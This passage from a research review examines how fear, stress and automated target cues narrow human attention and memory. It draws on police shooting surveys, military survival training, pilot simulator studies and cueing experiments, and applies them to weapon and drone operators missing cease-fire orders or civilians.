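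*Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings* (Klinger, 2001) used questionnaires and long interviews to ask 80 officers about 113 shootings in which they had hit someone. *Police Officers' Perceptual Distortions During Lethal Force Situations* (Klinger and Brunson, 2009) later analysed the same 113 shootings, so the two publications count as one body of evidence. The table adds two earlier surveys, by Solomon and Horn (1986) and by Hoenig and Roland (1998), which Artwohl summarises.

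| Survey | Tunnel vision | Heightened detail | Diminished sound | Intensified sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and Horn, 86 officers | 37% | 18% | 51% | 18% |
| Hoenig and Roland, 348 officers | 45% | 41% | 51% | 23% |
| Klinger, 113 shootings | 51% | 56% | 82% | 20% |
| Artwohl, 157 officers | 79% | 71% | 84% | 16% |

These experiences were common in all the surveys, but the reported rates varied, probably partly because the researchers found and questioned people in different ways. Hoenig and Roland surveyed officers three to five days after the shooting, just before a debriefing. Artwohl asked most of hers to wait until after a group debriefing, typically two to four weeks after the shooting, because officers often did not realise what they had missed until they heard other accounts. This is a sensible way to uncover gaps, but it also lets officers borrow each other's descriptions.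 Klinger recruited through acquaintances in the police, and about a third of the shootings in his study happened during operations by specialist tactical teams.

The answers also don't show whether officers had spatial tunnel vision or priority narrowing, because someone recalling a few seconds of violence is unlikely to know which it was.

### Before and during the shots

Klinger asked separately about the time before officers fired and the time during and just after. Officers reported diminished sound in 42 percent of shootings before firing and in 70 percent during and just after. They reported tunnel vision in 46 of the 113 shootings before firing and in 43 during and just after, but these were not all the same shootings. Tunnel vision went away in 15 shootings as the officer fired and began in 12 others. If operators' attention shifts as quickly, they may miss a warning the first time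 but notice it when somebody repeats it a few seconds later.

The muted sound was nearly always the officer's own gunfire, which many compared to a cap gun or pop gun. One tactical officer fired a burst from a submachine gun and heard the mechanism clack as it ejected the casings, but did not hear the shots. Temporary hearing loss from gunfire would not explain why he heard the quieter sound and missed the louder one. According to Blue Line's *Poise under pressure*, Artwohl's explanation is that the brain receives the sound but filters it out.

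Klinger suggested that officers' hearing may change earlier than they report. Officers know from the firing range how loud a shot should be, so they can tell when one is too quiet, but they have no such standard for other sounds. An officer cannot report missing a shout unless somebody later mentions it. Neither Artwohl nor Klinger counted missed shouts separately, although these would be the closest parallel to a missed order to cease fire. The trade article *Tunnel Vision and Auditory Exclusion Are Real* cites the police researcher Bill Lewinski as saying that officers often report never hearing a partner's shouted warning. This suggests that officers miss shouts but doesn't measure how often.

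Fear was also only weakly linked to these distortions. Klinger correlated the number of distortions that officers reported with whether they had feared for themselves or felt a rush of adrenaline. The strongest correlation was 0.22, so neither accounted for more than about 5 percent of the variation. Yes-or-no answers may have hidden a stronger link. Some officers also recognised the danger without feeling afraid, including one who shot a man immediately after being slashed with a large knife. He was under threat in the sense used here, but he would have answered no to Klinger's question about fear.

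### Missing something and forgetting it

Just over half of the officers in Artwohl's study reported memory loss for part of the event. As with eyewitnesses, a gap in an officer's memory does not show that the officer missed something at the time. One officer learned from his wife that he had phoned her during the chase before the shooting. He had no memory of the call, though he was almost certainly aware of it when he made it.

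Klinger could check officers' memory of how many shots they fired, because investigators had established the number. In 37 of the 113 shootings, officers could not give the exact count. They guessed too low in 21 cases and too high in four, and none of the eight who fired 13 or more rounds knew the total. One officer, shot at close range, did not know he had fired at all. These errors are better evidence than ticked boxes on a checklist, but an officer can lose count of shots he did perceive.

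Officers also have reasons to be careful about what they say. After 40 of the shootings they feared legal or administrative trouble, and several admitted lying to their agency's mental health staff about how they felt. Klinger offered them legally guaranteed confidentiality, which should have helped. But officers were describing 103 of the shootings at least a year later, and one of them 25 years later. A weapon crew under investigation would have similar reasons for caution. Not hearing an order is a common experience, but claiming not to have heard it is also a convenient defence.

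### Soldiers in mock captivity

The nearest military evidence on memory under severe stress comes from survival training rather than firefights. American survival schools hold trainees in a mock prison camp, give them little food or sleep, and interrogate them harshly. According to *Symptoms of Dissociation in Humans Experiencing Acute, Uncontrollable Stress* (2001), healthy soldiers afterwards commonly reported dissociation, a sense of detachment or unreality. Nearly all of one group of 94 said they had seen the world as if through a fog. The symptoms were milder in Special Forces soldiers than in general infantry.

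Taylor and Morgan (2014), in *Spontaneous and Deliberate Dissociative States in Military Personnel*, reported that 13 percent of trainees detached themselves on purpose, and that about three-quarters of these trainees found it helpful. Withdrawing attention may therefore sometimes be a way of coping rather than a failure of control.

In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) tested whether 509 military personnel in training could recognise their interrogators. Many could not identify someone who had physically confronted them for more than 30 minutes, according to Innovations Report's *Eyewitness memory poor in highly intense and stressful situations*. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025) reports that nearly seven in ten people in the high-stress condition made mistaken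 identifications. Participants who were absolutely certain were no more accurate than those who had doubts.

These trainees had plenty of time to look at the interrogator. At the Navy's school, students must face the interrogator and keep eye contact, and the instructor physically punishes them if they do not. Remembering something poorly is therefore weak evidence that a person never looked at it. Hunger and lack of sleep probably also contributed, so the result is a poor guide to what a crew would remember after a minute under attack.

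Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) showed how easily such memories change in a study of 861 Navy and Marine personnel, *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher handed some of the trainees a photograph of a different man and asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket. When they later looked through nine photographs that did not include the real interrogator, more than half of the trainees in some conditions picked the wrong man. Other trainees answered a questionnaire with leading questions, such as a request to describe the interrogator's weapon, and these questions affected what they remembered about weapons and glasses.

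The finding bears on Artwohl's group debriefings, where officers heard other versions of the shooting before they filled in the survey. A weapon crew that discusses an engagement before giving statements runs the same risk. Stress at the time of recall, such as during an interview, also generally impairs memory, according to *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*. Researchers agree less about stress during the event. Eyewitness studies mostly find that it harms memory, but basic memory research is less consistent.

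### Attention without accuracy

In *Myths of trauma memory*, Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024) argue against a conclusion some people draw from research on narrowing, that a frightened person at least gets the central facts right. They criticise expert witnesses for the prosecution in sexual assault trials, who tell juries that victims remember central details accurately and that these memories resist distortion. Davis and colleagues accept that emotion narrows attention, but they dispute what attention narrows to and what follows from that.

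They argue first that nobody can easily predict which details will be central for a particular person. Survivors of assaults have remembered wallpaper or a smell, and may have paid no attention to what matters most to a court. It can also be unclear whether emotion caused the narrowing, because something horrific may itself hold a person's attention as well as produce the emotion.

Their other main argument is that people store mostly an interpretation of what they attended to. Expectations and emotion both shape that interpretation, and a frightened person tends to read events in a way that makes sense of the fear. In one case from Artwohl's survey, an officer saw a suspect point a gun at his partner, fired, and saw the partner go down in a spray of blood. The partner was unharmed and the suspect had never fired, so the officer saw something that did not happen even though he was looking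 in the right place.

The article is about courtroom testimony and applies to weapon crews by analogy, but its argument does not depend on the setting. A supervisor who expects a missile to dive might look at a rising altitude figure and remember it as falling. If investigators assumed the crew had missed the figure, they would recommend making it bigger, which might not have prevented the error.

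### Heart rates in simulated police calls

Better evidence would come from recording events and people's physical reactions as they happen. *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance during—and memory following—simulated police encounters* (Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen, 2025) analysed recordings of 57 Canadian officers who wore heart-rate monitors during two live exercises with actors. In one, a man was holding a knife he had just taken from his suicidal girlfriend. In the other, a homeowner with a crowbar was fighting an intruder while his wife hid nearby and shouted "Stop!" Each exercise lasted less than a minute on average, and the officer should not have fired in either.

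Instructors questioned the officers immediately afterwards. Everyone reported the knife, and 98 percent reported the crowbar, but only 32 percent reported a backpack in the corner. Seventy-eight percent reported seeing or hearing the shouting woman. Only 58 percent worked out which man was the homeowner, and those who had noticed the woman were more likely to understand the situation.

This looks like attention narrowing to weapons, but the officers did not repeat the exercises while calm. Perhaps a relaxed officer would also overlook a backpack during a fight.

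Officers with higher heart rates during the exercises were less likely to shoot by mistake. Those whose hearts beat faster during the briefing were more likely to understand the knife scene and to choose the right level of force in the crowbar scene. But they also tended to position themselves worse in the crowbar scene, mainly by standing too close. Marlatte and colleagues suggest that tunnel vision may explain the poor positioning, although they did not measure where officers looked.

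The researchers describe the helpful level of arousal as moderate, in line with the upside-down U that Easterbrook tried to explain. Their analysis could not show this, because it tested whether performance rose or fell steadily with heart rate, not whether it peaked in the middle. There were also only eight mistaken shootings, seven of them in the knife scene, and the researchers examined many correlations in small groups. Officers with low heart rates may simply not have been taking the voluntary exercise seriously. Still, the results count against the idea that more arousal always means less awareness. So does a 2001 study of 44 soldiers described in *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings*, in which those with a larger stress-hormone response to interrogation performed better during it.

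Officers who shot by mistake later remembered less. Marlatte and colleagues think the error disrupted their memory, perhaps because they were dwelling on it. The officers could also have made the error because they had noticed less in the first place. An officer who never noticed the woman's wounds or took in what the actors were saying would have had less reason to hold fire. Either way, officers who shoot by mistake may be able to tell investigators less about what happened, even though their accounts are the ones investigators most need.

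### The trouble with heart-rate thresholds

Artwohl's and Klinger's police surveys cannot show whether tunnel vision and auditory exclusion begin at a particular heart rate, because neither researcher had heart-rate recordings from the shootings. Some trainers teach that there is such a threshold, and a chart associated with the American trainers Dave Grossman and Bruce Siddle places it at about 175 beats per minute.

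Heart rate also depends on much besides fear. For *Stress-Activity Mapping*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2019) tracked officers' movements during real shifts because exertion also raises heart rate. Earlier studies they review found averages of 99 to 124 beats per minute when patrol officers used force, but 160 to 180 when tactical officers did things such as pointing a gun at a suspect. It would be odd if tactical teams routinely lost their peripheral vision while patrol officers in a struggle kept theirs. Leibowitz's runners reached their maximum heart rate and still responded normally to lights at the side, which is further evidence against a fixed limit.

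Resting heart rates also differ between people. Among the Canadian officers they ranged from 55 to 101 beats per minute, so a reading of 115 would be about double one officer's normal rate and only slightly above another's. Most of the officers failed to report the backpack in the crowbar exercise, although their heart rates peaked at an average of only 115. A weapon supervisor sits still, and the freezing response can slow the heart under threat, so a system with a threshold of 175 beats per minute might never detect that its operator was frightened.

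### Voice warnings at a weapon console

The police evidence is a good reason not to rely on voice alone to stop an engagement, but it does not show how often a supervisor would miss an order to cease fire. The sounds officers heard as muted were mostly gunshots, whereas a spoken order is quieter, less expected and conveys meaning. The best available parallel is the shouting woman, whom about a fifth of officers failed to report.

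Turning up the volume may not help, since some officers did not hear their own guns fire. Requiring the supervisor to repeat the order aloud would probably be more useful. The caller would then know within seconds whether the supervisor had heard it and, if not, could repeat it or send it another way, such as a signal on the main display. Experiments on unheard cockpit alarms also support using a second channel. Repeating the order aloud would take a few seconds, which may be a large part of the time available.

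A supervisor who repeats an order has heard it but may still not act on it. In the crowbar exercise, more than three-quarters of the officers noticed the woman, but only a third spoke to her. Where the weapon allows it, an order to cease fire could therefore also pause the launch directly, so that stopping does not depend on a frightened supervisor hearing the order and acting on it.

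## How automated target cues and head-up displays hold attention

Police officers in a shooting are usually in danger, but attentional tunneling can affect someone looking at a display in complete safety. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, named four conditions that produce it, none of which is fear: head-up displays, compelling three-dimensional displays, dealing with a fault, and the complacency that automation can cause.

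*A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes Wickens's definition of attentional tunneling in full. Under this definition, people are tunneling when they attend to one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting everything else. A supervisor who watches an incoming missile for 15 of the 20 seconds available is therefore not necessarily tunneling, since that may be the best use of the time. Because the optimum is hard to calculate, most experimenters check whether people miss something important that they could have seen.

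### An aircraft on the runway

A head-up display is a transparent screen that shows figures such as speed and altitude over the pilot's view through the windscreen, so the pilot does not have to look down. In a 1980 simulator experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price, pilots made many practice landings with one before another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. Some pilots continued landing as if it were not there, according to *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001).

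The psychologist Stanley Roscoe attributed the problem to eye focus, arguing that head-up displays cause pilots to focus too close, which would blur the distant runway. However, two later studies found a similar failure on ordinary computer screens, where the figures and the scene are the same distance from the viewer. Poor focus may add to the problem in a real cockpit, but it cannot be the only cause.

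Foyle and colleagues tested whether the position of a digital altitude reading matters. They had 32 young men fly a simulated aircraft along a winding path marked by pyramids on the ground while holding an altitude of 100 feet. The reading appeared directly over the path, in one of three places at least 7.7 degrees away from it, or not at all. It helped the men hold their altitude about equally well wherever it appeared. But they followed the path less accurately when the reading lay over it than when the reading was elsewhere. They also followed it slightly less accurately than with no reading, although that difference was marginally significant.

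On a screen 65 centimetres away, 7.7 degrees is about 9 centimetres. Foyle and colleagues suggest that people who have to move their eyes become aware of what they are attending to, whereas people looking at two overlapping things may not realise they are taking in only one. Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005) discuss another explanation in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, which is that people group the symbols into a single object and attend to it separately from the scene behind.

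The result complicates the usual advice to put important information close to where the operator is looking. An altitude figure printed over a drone's video might be worse than one a few centimetres to the side. However, the men were doing two continuous tasks rather than watching for a rare warning, and Foyle and colleagues tested no distances between zero and 7.7 degrees.

Pilots performed better overall with head-up displays than with instruments lower in the cockpit in a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Wickens and Yeh (2018) describe in *Display Compellingness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots using head-up displays were slightly worse at detecting events during landing, but the difference was statistically significant only for unexpected events.

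### The highway in the sky

Hazard detection suffers more with a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the route that the pilot flies along as if through a tunnel. In 2009, Wickens and Alexander summarised seven simulator studies that combined this picture with a computer-drawn view of the terrain, on a screen inside the cockpit. The display usually helped pilots stay on course. Occasionally a hazard, such as a blimp, appeared outside the window but not on any of the cockpit's navigation displays. Pilots with the highway missed 52 percent of these hazards, against 28 percent in the comparison condition.

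Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, found almost the same gap when they pooled results from 35 simulator studies. Pilots missed 55 percent of truly surprising events outside the window when flying with a highway-in-the-sky display and 26 percent without one. The two sets of studies probably overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

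Surprise had a similar effect. Pilots missed 50 percent of outside events when nothing had gone wrong before, but only 23 percent after an earlier failure. A weapon crew that has never had a false track may therefore be at more risk than one that had one recently.

Location also mattered. Pilots missed 55 percent of unexpected events outside the window but only 19 percent of those shown on the instruments. An air-defence supervisor in a closed room gets nearly all their information from instruments, so the figures for blimps and blocked runways may overstate how often a supervisor would miss an unexpected event.

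### A nuclear device beside a tank

Target cueing is closer to what weapon operators use. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested it on eight military personnel and eight civilians. Each sat in a small room with pictures of hilly terrain on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. They acted as scouts, searching for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, and also had to press a button whenever a bar on the display passed a mark.

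The display cued every tank and half the mines, but never soldiers. An arrow pointed towards the target, and an aiming mark called a reticle appeared once the target was in view. One scene in ten also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device was never cued, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and the experimenters had told everyone that reporting it took priority.

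People found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They reported the nuclear device in 72 percent of the scenes where it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 percent where it was near a cued tank. The effect was no smaller for military personnel than for civilians. Nobody was in danger, so the cue seems to have been enough to make people overlook the most important object in the scene.

Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. The device was always near a tank in cued scenes and near a soldier in uncued scenes, so some of the difference might be due to the tanks, if they were easier to see. Each search also ended when the person reported a first target, so someone who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it could not go on to find the device. The cue may therefore have shortened the search more than it narrowed attention.

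A weapon operator could stop looking too early and approve a strike as soon as the marked target is confirmed. If that is the problem, requiring operators to keep looking for a few more seconds should help, but the extra time may help less if the cue itself keeps them from noticing what is around it.

Half the participants had a world-referenced display, whose symbols moved as the head turned so that they stayed aligned with the terrain and the reticle sat on the target. The others had a screen-referenced display, whose arrow and reticle stayed in a fixed place near the bottom. On this display, the reticle meant only that the target was somewhere in view. When the device was near soldiers, participants found it more often with the world-referenced display. The trend was the same when it was near tanks, but could be due to chance.

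Yeh and colleagues think the advantage arose because symbols that move with the terrain help people attend to the symbols and the terrain at once. They do not attribute it to the more precise reticle, because it appeared even in scenes without a cue. But people with this display were less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones, and the military personnel took about 0.6 seconds longer to do it. Yeh and colleagues could not explain why. An overlay that helps people notice a bystander could therefore also make it harder for them to recognise a friendly vehicle.

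### Why a better cue can hide more

A simple model of visual search explains part of the problem. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use it to predict how long people take to find one object among many similar ones:

unaided search time = *a* + *nT* ÷ 2

search time with a perfect cue = *a* + *T*

Here *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time to inspect each one, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. The equation divides by two because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half of the objects. In an earlier experiment by the same group, one kind of cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate that *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* was 0.29 seconds, so the cue removed almost all the inspection time and left mainly the time for confirming and responding.

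Unaided searchers also come across things they were not looking for during those inspections. If they inspect objects in random order, they have an even chance of looking at any particular bystander before they reach the target. With a perfect cue they go straight to the target, which saves time but means they inspect nobody else. Real searchers do better than the model because they notice some objects without inspecting them one by one, as the 53 percent who found the device near a cued tank did.

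Trust in the cues adds to the effect. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel search for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either always or 75 percent of the time. Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But people were more likely to notice an unexpected target beside a cued one when the cues were less reliable.

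People seem to have learned how much they needed to check for themselves. If software has marked every dangerous object for a month, an operator has good reason to treat unmarked objects as harmless. This resembles Hockey's finding that people in loud noise neglected the lights that rarely came on. Ignoring unmarked objects is usually sensible, but it is disastrous when the software fails to mark a dangerous one.

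Making the software worse so that operators trust it less would be foolish. Suppose it marks the wrong object in 25 of 100 scenes and the operator catches 15 of these errors, leaving 10. If better software makes 5 errors and the operator, who trusts it more, catches only 1, that leaves 4. Fewer errors get through, even though the operator catches a fifth of them instead of three-fifths. The danger is that an organisation continues to count the operator as a strong independent check.

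### Cues that mark the wrong object

Automated target cues can contribute to two kinds of error. In automation bias, the operator accepts a wrong cue, for example by approving a strike on a farmer's truck that a targeting program has marked with a yellow box. In attentional tunneling, a correct cue distracts the operator from something beside it, as when the box is on a military truck and the operator overlooks a farmer walking past. Better software should reduce the first kind of error but could make the second more common.

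To study wrong cues, Warden and colleagues asked 56 people to find a particular object among 48 in a room. They wore augmented-reality headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view. People searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing at the object, a small map with its position highlighted, or a picture of it that stayed in view. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17 percent of trials for the other.

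The arrow and the map helped more than the picture. But when the cues were wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective cue without checking. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with soldiers in which an arrow on a helmet display was likewise more useful than a handheld display when it was right and more harmful when it was wrong.

The picture gave no location, so people still had to search, but they could compare each candidate with it. With the arrow or map, they had to rely on memory. A weapon display might mark the suspected target and keep a reference image of the expected vehicle beside it. That would help an operator check the marked object, but it probably wouldn't help them notice a person standing next to it.

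Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, tested for automation bias and attentional tunneling in three experiments, which used a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and for a rarer, more important target that never was. They found targets more efficiently with cues but tended to follow wrong cues blindly, slightly more so when one cue gave the general direction and another the exact place. Warden found only a trend towards missing the important target, so her experiments are stronger evidence of automation bias than of attentional tunneling.

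### Keeping a moving target in a circle

Aiming can also take up attention. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) tested 18 military pilots in a simulated fighter, with a projected image in place of a helmet display. The pilots flew as if in cloud, with only an artificial horizon to show whether their wings were level. They had to correct the aircraft whenever it rolled, and in most runs they also moved their heads to keep a drifting cross inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees wide (the full width of the display) or 1.5 degrees wide (about the precision needed to aim a weapon).

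After a minute of mild disturbance, the aircraft rolled steadily to one side for 12 seconds, too gently for a pilot in a real aircraft to feel. A minute of stronger disturbance followed. The table gives the average number of times per minute that pilots pushed the stick the wrong way during the two minutes of disturbance, and their reactions to the steady roll.

| | No aiming | Large circle | Small circle |
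|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way corrections per minute | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Greatest roll angle during the steady roll | 11.4° | 14.3° | 17.9° |
| Pilots who steered the wrong way during the steady roll | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Pilots kept the cross inside the large circle almost all the time, so the task was easy, but they still made more mistakes than when they had nothing to aim at. They averaged about 3,000 flight hours, and both pieces of information were on the same display.

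Van der Burg and colleagues interpret this as attentional tunneling, but the wrong-way corrections may have another cause. Pilots following the cross with their heads sometimes had to push the stick in the opposite direction, which is confusing in itself. The late response to the steady roll is better evidence that attention was elsewhere, although the delay was reliable only with the small circle. Even that delay could be the ordinary effect of doing two things at once. The experimenters had told the pilots that both tasks were equally important, so somewhat worse performance on each was to be expected.

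A drone operator who keeps a crosshair on a moving vehicle has a similar task, and might respond late to a change in a sensor's status even if the status is shown close to the crosshair. Decluttering the screen might not help much. Van der Burg and colleagues added about 54 irrelevant crosses in some runs, which irritated the pilots but had no measurable effect on their performance.

### Expected misses in 1,000 scenes

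Cueing can improve an operator's overall record while making the worst mistakes more common. Suppose a drone operator searches 1,000 scenes, each with one military target, and 100 of them also have a civilian nearby whom the software does not mark. Assume that the operator misses 10 percent of targets without cueing and 2 percent with it. Assume also that the operator misses civilians as often as people missed the nuclear device, which was 28 percent of the time near an uncued target and 47 percent near a cued one.

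| | Without cueing | With cueing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | 100 | 20 |
| Missed civilians | 28 | 47 |
| All misses | 128 | 67 |

Cueing cuts the total number of misses almost in half. The operator misses 80 fewer targets but 19 more civilians. A test that counted only targets, or all misses together, would show a clear success and hide the increase in missed civilians. On these numbers, cueing does net harm if missing a civilian is more than about 4.2 times as bad as missing a target (80 ÷ 19).

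The miss rates for targets are invented, and the rates for civilians come from a laboratory search for a conspicuous object that people knew they might see. An inconspicuous civilian would probably be harder to notice with or without a cue. The calculation also leaves out wrong cues and assumes that the operator stops searching after finding the target. It still shows that an evaluation should report missed civilians separately from missed targets.

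### Whether fear and cueing add or multiply

A weapon operator may be frightened and following a cue at the same time. Cueing alone raises the number of missed civilians from 28 to 47 in the 100 scenes that contain one. Suppose that threat alone raises it from 28 to 42. If the two effects add, the operator misses 61 with both (28 + 14 + 19). If they multiply, the operator misses about 70 (47 × 1.5), because threat makes misses one and a half times as common with or without a cue.

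Arousal-biased competition, the theory that arousal strengthens existing priorities, suggests that combining a target box with fear would be especially harmful, because the box raises the priority of the marked target and fear then amplifies it. Attentional control theory allows for the opposite effect, since an anxious operator who keeps glancing around the screen, as threatened pilots did in Vine's study, might look away from the box more often than a calm one. The effects could also overlap, so that fear narrows attention little further if the operator is already fixed on the box.

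The cueing experiments by Yeh, Warden and their colleagues did not vary threat, so they cannot show whether it changes how cues hold attention. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues come closer with a computer model that predicts where pilots look. It predicted that pilots using a traffic display to keep their distance from other aircraft would miss 62 percent of surprising events outside, and 83 percent if they were also handling an engine failure. But the researchers modeled the engine failure by assuming that it narrows pilots' attention, so the higher figure follows from that assumption.

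A direct test would need four conditions: calm or threatened, with or without a cue. Begault and colleagues point out that experimenters can usually surprise a participant only once in a block of trials. If each person met only one unmarked civilian, the test would need roughly 800 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of telling 61 misses from 70. Testing the same people repeatedly would require far fewer, but they would soon learn to look for civilians.

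A weapons programme could run a smaller experiment with its own crews and software, and this could still detect a large combined effect of threat and cues. The experiment should include a calm condition with cues, because Yeh's participants missed nearly half of the devices beside cued tanks even though they were under no threat. If a crew does as badly when calm, reducing their fear will not solve the problem.

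## Whether remote operators narrow their attention when they are in no danger

Many of the people who overlooked a nuclear device beside a cued tank were sitting safely in a small room. A drone crew thousands of kilometres from the fighting could presumably overlook a civilian in the same way, without being afraid. It is harder to say whether the crew's attention would also narrow further, as it seems to under threat, because nothing on the screen can hurt them but somebody else may die if they make a mistake.

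### Three degrees of exposure

Weapon operators differ in how much danger they face and in where it comes from.

| Crew | Danger to the operators | Where the danger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ship or air-defence crew under attack | The weapon they are trying to stop may hit them | On the display, as the track they are working on |
| Drone team near the front | The enemy may locate their position and strike it | Mostly off the display, for example as the sound of a drone overhead |
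| Drone crew thousands of kilometres away | None from the engagement | Nowhere |

If fear draws attention to its source, these crews should miss different things. A frightened supervisor on a ship would concentrate on the hostile symbol. A frightened drone team near the front might listen for aircraft overhead and neglect its video, a lapse that would look more like distraction than tunnel vision.

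Teams of this kind are common in Ukraine, where both sides hunt each other's drone pilots. They would be worth studying, but research on drones and stress in that war may concern other people. The 2026 review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact on post-traumatic stress disorder in military personnel* has a passage on Ukraine, but it is about people exposed to drone attacks, not the teams who fly the drones. Reports that front-line pilots are afraid or exhausted would also reveal little about attention unless someone had measured what the pilots missed.

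### What a physically safe crew may fear

Even a distant crew can be under threat in the sense used here. They may hear troops under fire asking for help over the radio. They may also fear killing the wrong person or being blamed in an investigation.

Fear for the troops could make an operator concentrate on the armed men and miss a child near them, while fear of killing a civilian could draw attention to the child, so that the operator may be slower to notice that the armed men have moved. A wish to protect American forces was part of the background to the mistaken strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021.

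Crews may also have little time, for example if a target is about to drive into a crowded market. A short deadline can overload even a calm crew and make them miss things. The deadline becomes a threat only when the crew fears what will happen if they are late.

### The two arguments

One argument that threat does not narrow remote operators' attention has three premises: that narrowing is part of a bodily defence that helps people concentrate on whatever might injure them, that this defence starts only when people believe they may be injured, and that a crew in Nevada knows it is safe. If all three are true, anything the crew misses must have another cause, such as overload, monotony or the display.

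The opposing argument is that drone crews' attention also narrows during strikes. Its premises are that arousal or state anxiety narrows attention whatever the cause, and that physically safe people can become aroused or anxious about harm to others or to their own standing, as drone crews do during strikes.

Both arguments are valid, so the disagreement is about the premises. Evidence that safe people become anxious counts against the claim that the defence needs a risk of injury, but only if their attention also changes. The opposing argument depends most on the claim that the cause of arousal doesn't matter. Kahneman and the NASA reviewers both warned against assuming this, and researchers still dispute whether threat or arousal causes the narrowing. Threat-of-shock experiments cannot settle the matter either, because the volunteers expected to be shocked.

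### Soldiers who thought they had injured a man

Researchers working for the US Army ran the most relevant experiment. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes how they first tried to frighten soldiers with physical danger. Soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet above the ground while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead, but most reported excitement and enjoyment. The researchers concluded that soldiers did not believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat, and began staging accidents instead of trying to make exercises look dangerous.

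In one of these, a soldier working alone in a bunker connected wires and threw a switch, which set off five pounds of TNT in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom asked whether he was sure he had wired it correctly, and later told him that a man was badly hurt and that he must phone for help. The phone did not work. To repair it, the soldier had to follow a wiring diagram and then move 20 wires to new terminals. He also had to press a button whenever a light on the front of the phone came on. Hidden equipment timed his responses.

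Twenty-eight soldiers went through this staged accident. Another 23 did the same repair believing they were phoning for rations, and 20 more thought they were taking a test. The soldiers who believed they had hurt someone reported much more stress than the others. Their blood also contained fewer eosinophils, white blood cells that become scarcer under stress, than it did about a week later. This difference appeared in 15 of 16 cases, while the other groups showed no reliable change.

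These soldiers were slower than the test group to begin the repair and slower at both wiring tasks, but the groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they responded to the light. This is almost the reverse of the result in Weltman's fake pressure chamber, where frightened men did the main task as well as others but missed more lights. Responsibility for an injury affected the soldiers' performance, but not in the way Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts.

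The result is not strong evidence against narrowing, because the light was neither far away nor plainly unimportant. It was on the phone the participants were repairing, and they had instructions to respond to it at once. Berkun and colleagues also did not report reaction times, so the groups may have differed by an amount too small for the test to detect.

Interviews afterwards suggested that some soldiers had used fewer cues. One could not remove a screwed-down panel because he did not think to use the screwdriver on the shelf beside him. Many kept ringing the dead phone although a placard on the front explained what to do. The interviewer described a marked narrowing of perception in some soldiers, but did not count them or say how often the calmer groups made similar mistakes.

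The same researchers also staged a threat to the soldiers themselves. Soldiers alone at a radio post heard that artillery shells were landing in their area by mistake, and explosions went off nearby. Ten of 29 ran away, compared with none of the 40 in the control groups. Those who stayed repaired their radios about as fast on average as the control groups, but their times varied more.

The two experiments show that people can be badly stressed without being in danger, provided they believe that the harm to someone else is real. They do not show that guilt impairs people more than danger does. The ten who fled were probably among the most frightened, and their repair times were not in the comparison. The control groups at the radio post also reported an unexpectedly high level of stress. An ethics committee would probably not approve either experiment today, because the soldiers did not know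 they were taking part in one.

### An audience and other people's distress

A threat to a person's standing can also affect where they look. Vine's pilots were in no physical danger in the simulator, but their licences were at stake, and those who felt threatened looked around the cockpit more. *Cognitive tunneling* found mixed results when an audience judged the participants. Social threat may therefore disturb attention without narrowing it.

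Seeing someone else under stress can produce a physical reaction, even through a screen. The Max Planck Society's *Your stress is my stress* describes an experiment in which observers watched another person go through a stress test. Cortisol rose significantly in 30 percent of those who watched through a one-way mirror and in 24 percent of those who watched by video. It rose in 40 percent of observers who watched their partner and in 10 percent of those who watched a stranger. A crew might likewise react less to unfamiliar troops than to a unit they had supported for months.

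People who watch someone else under stress may react with a slower heartbeat. Dimitroff, Kardan and colleagues (2017), in *Physiological dynamics of stress contagion*, showed 63 people one-minute videos of strangers speaking. The stressed speakers' hearts beat about 92 times per minute, up from 71 at rest, but the observers' hearts slowed while watching them. Dimitroff and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of freezing, since the observers had no need to act.

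Drone crews watching an ambush before they have permission to fire are in a similar position, so their heart rates might fall while they are under stress and rise once they have to act. Neither experiment measured what the observers failed to notice.

### What drone crews report and what instruments record

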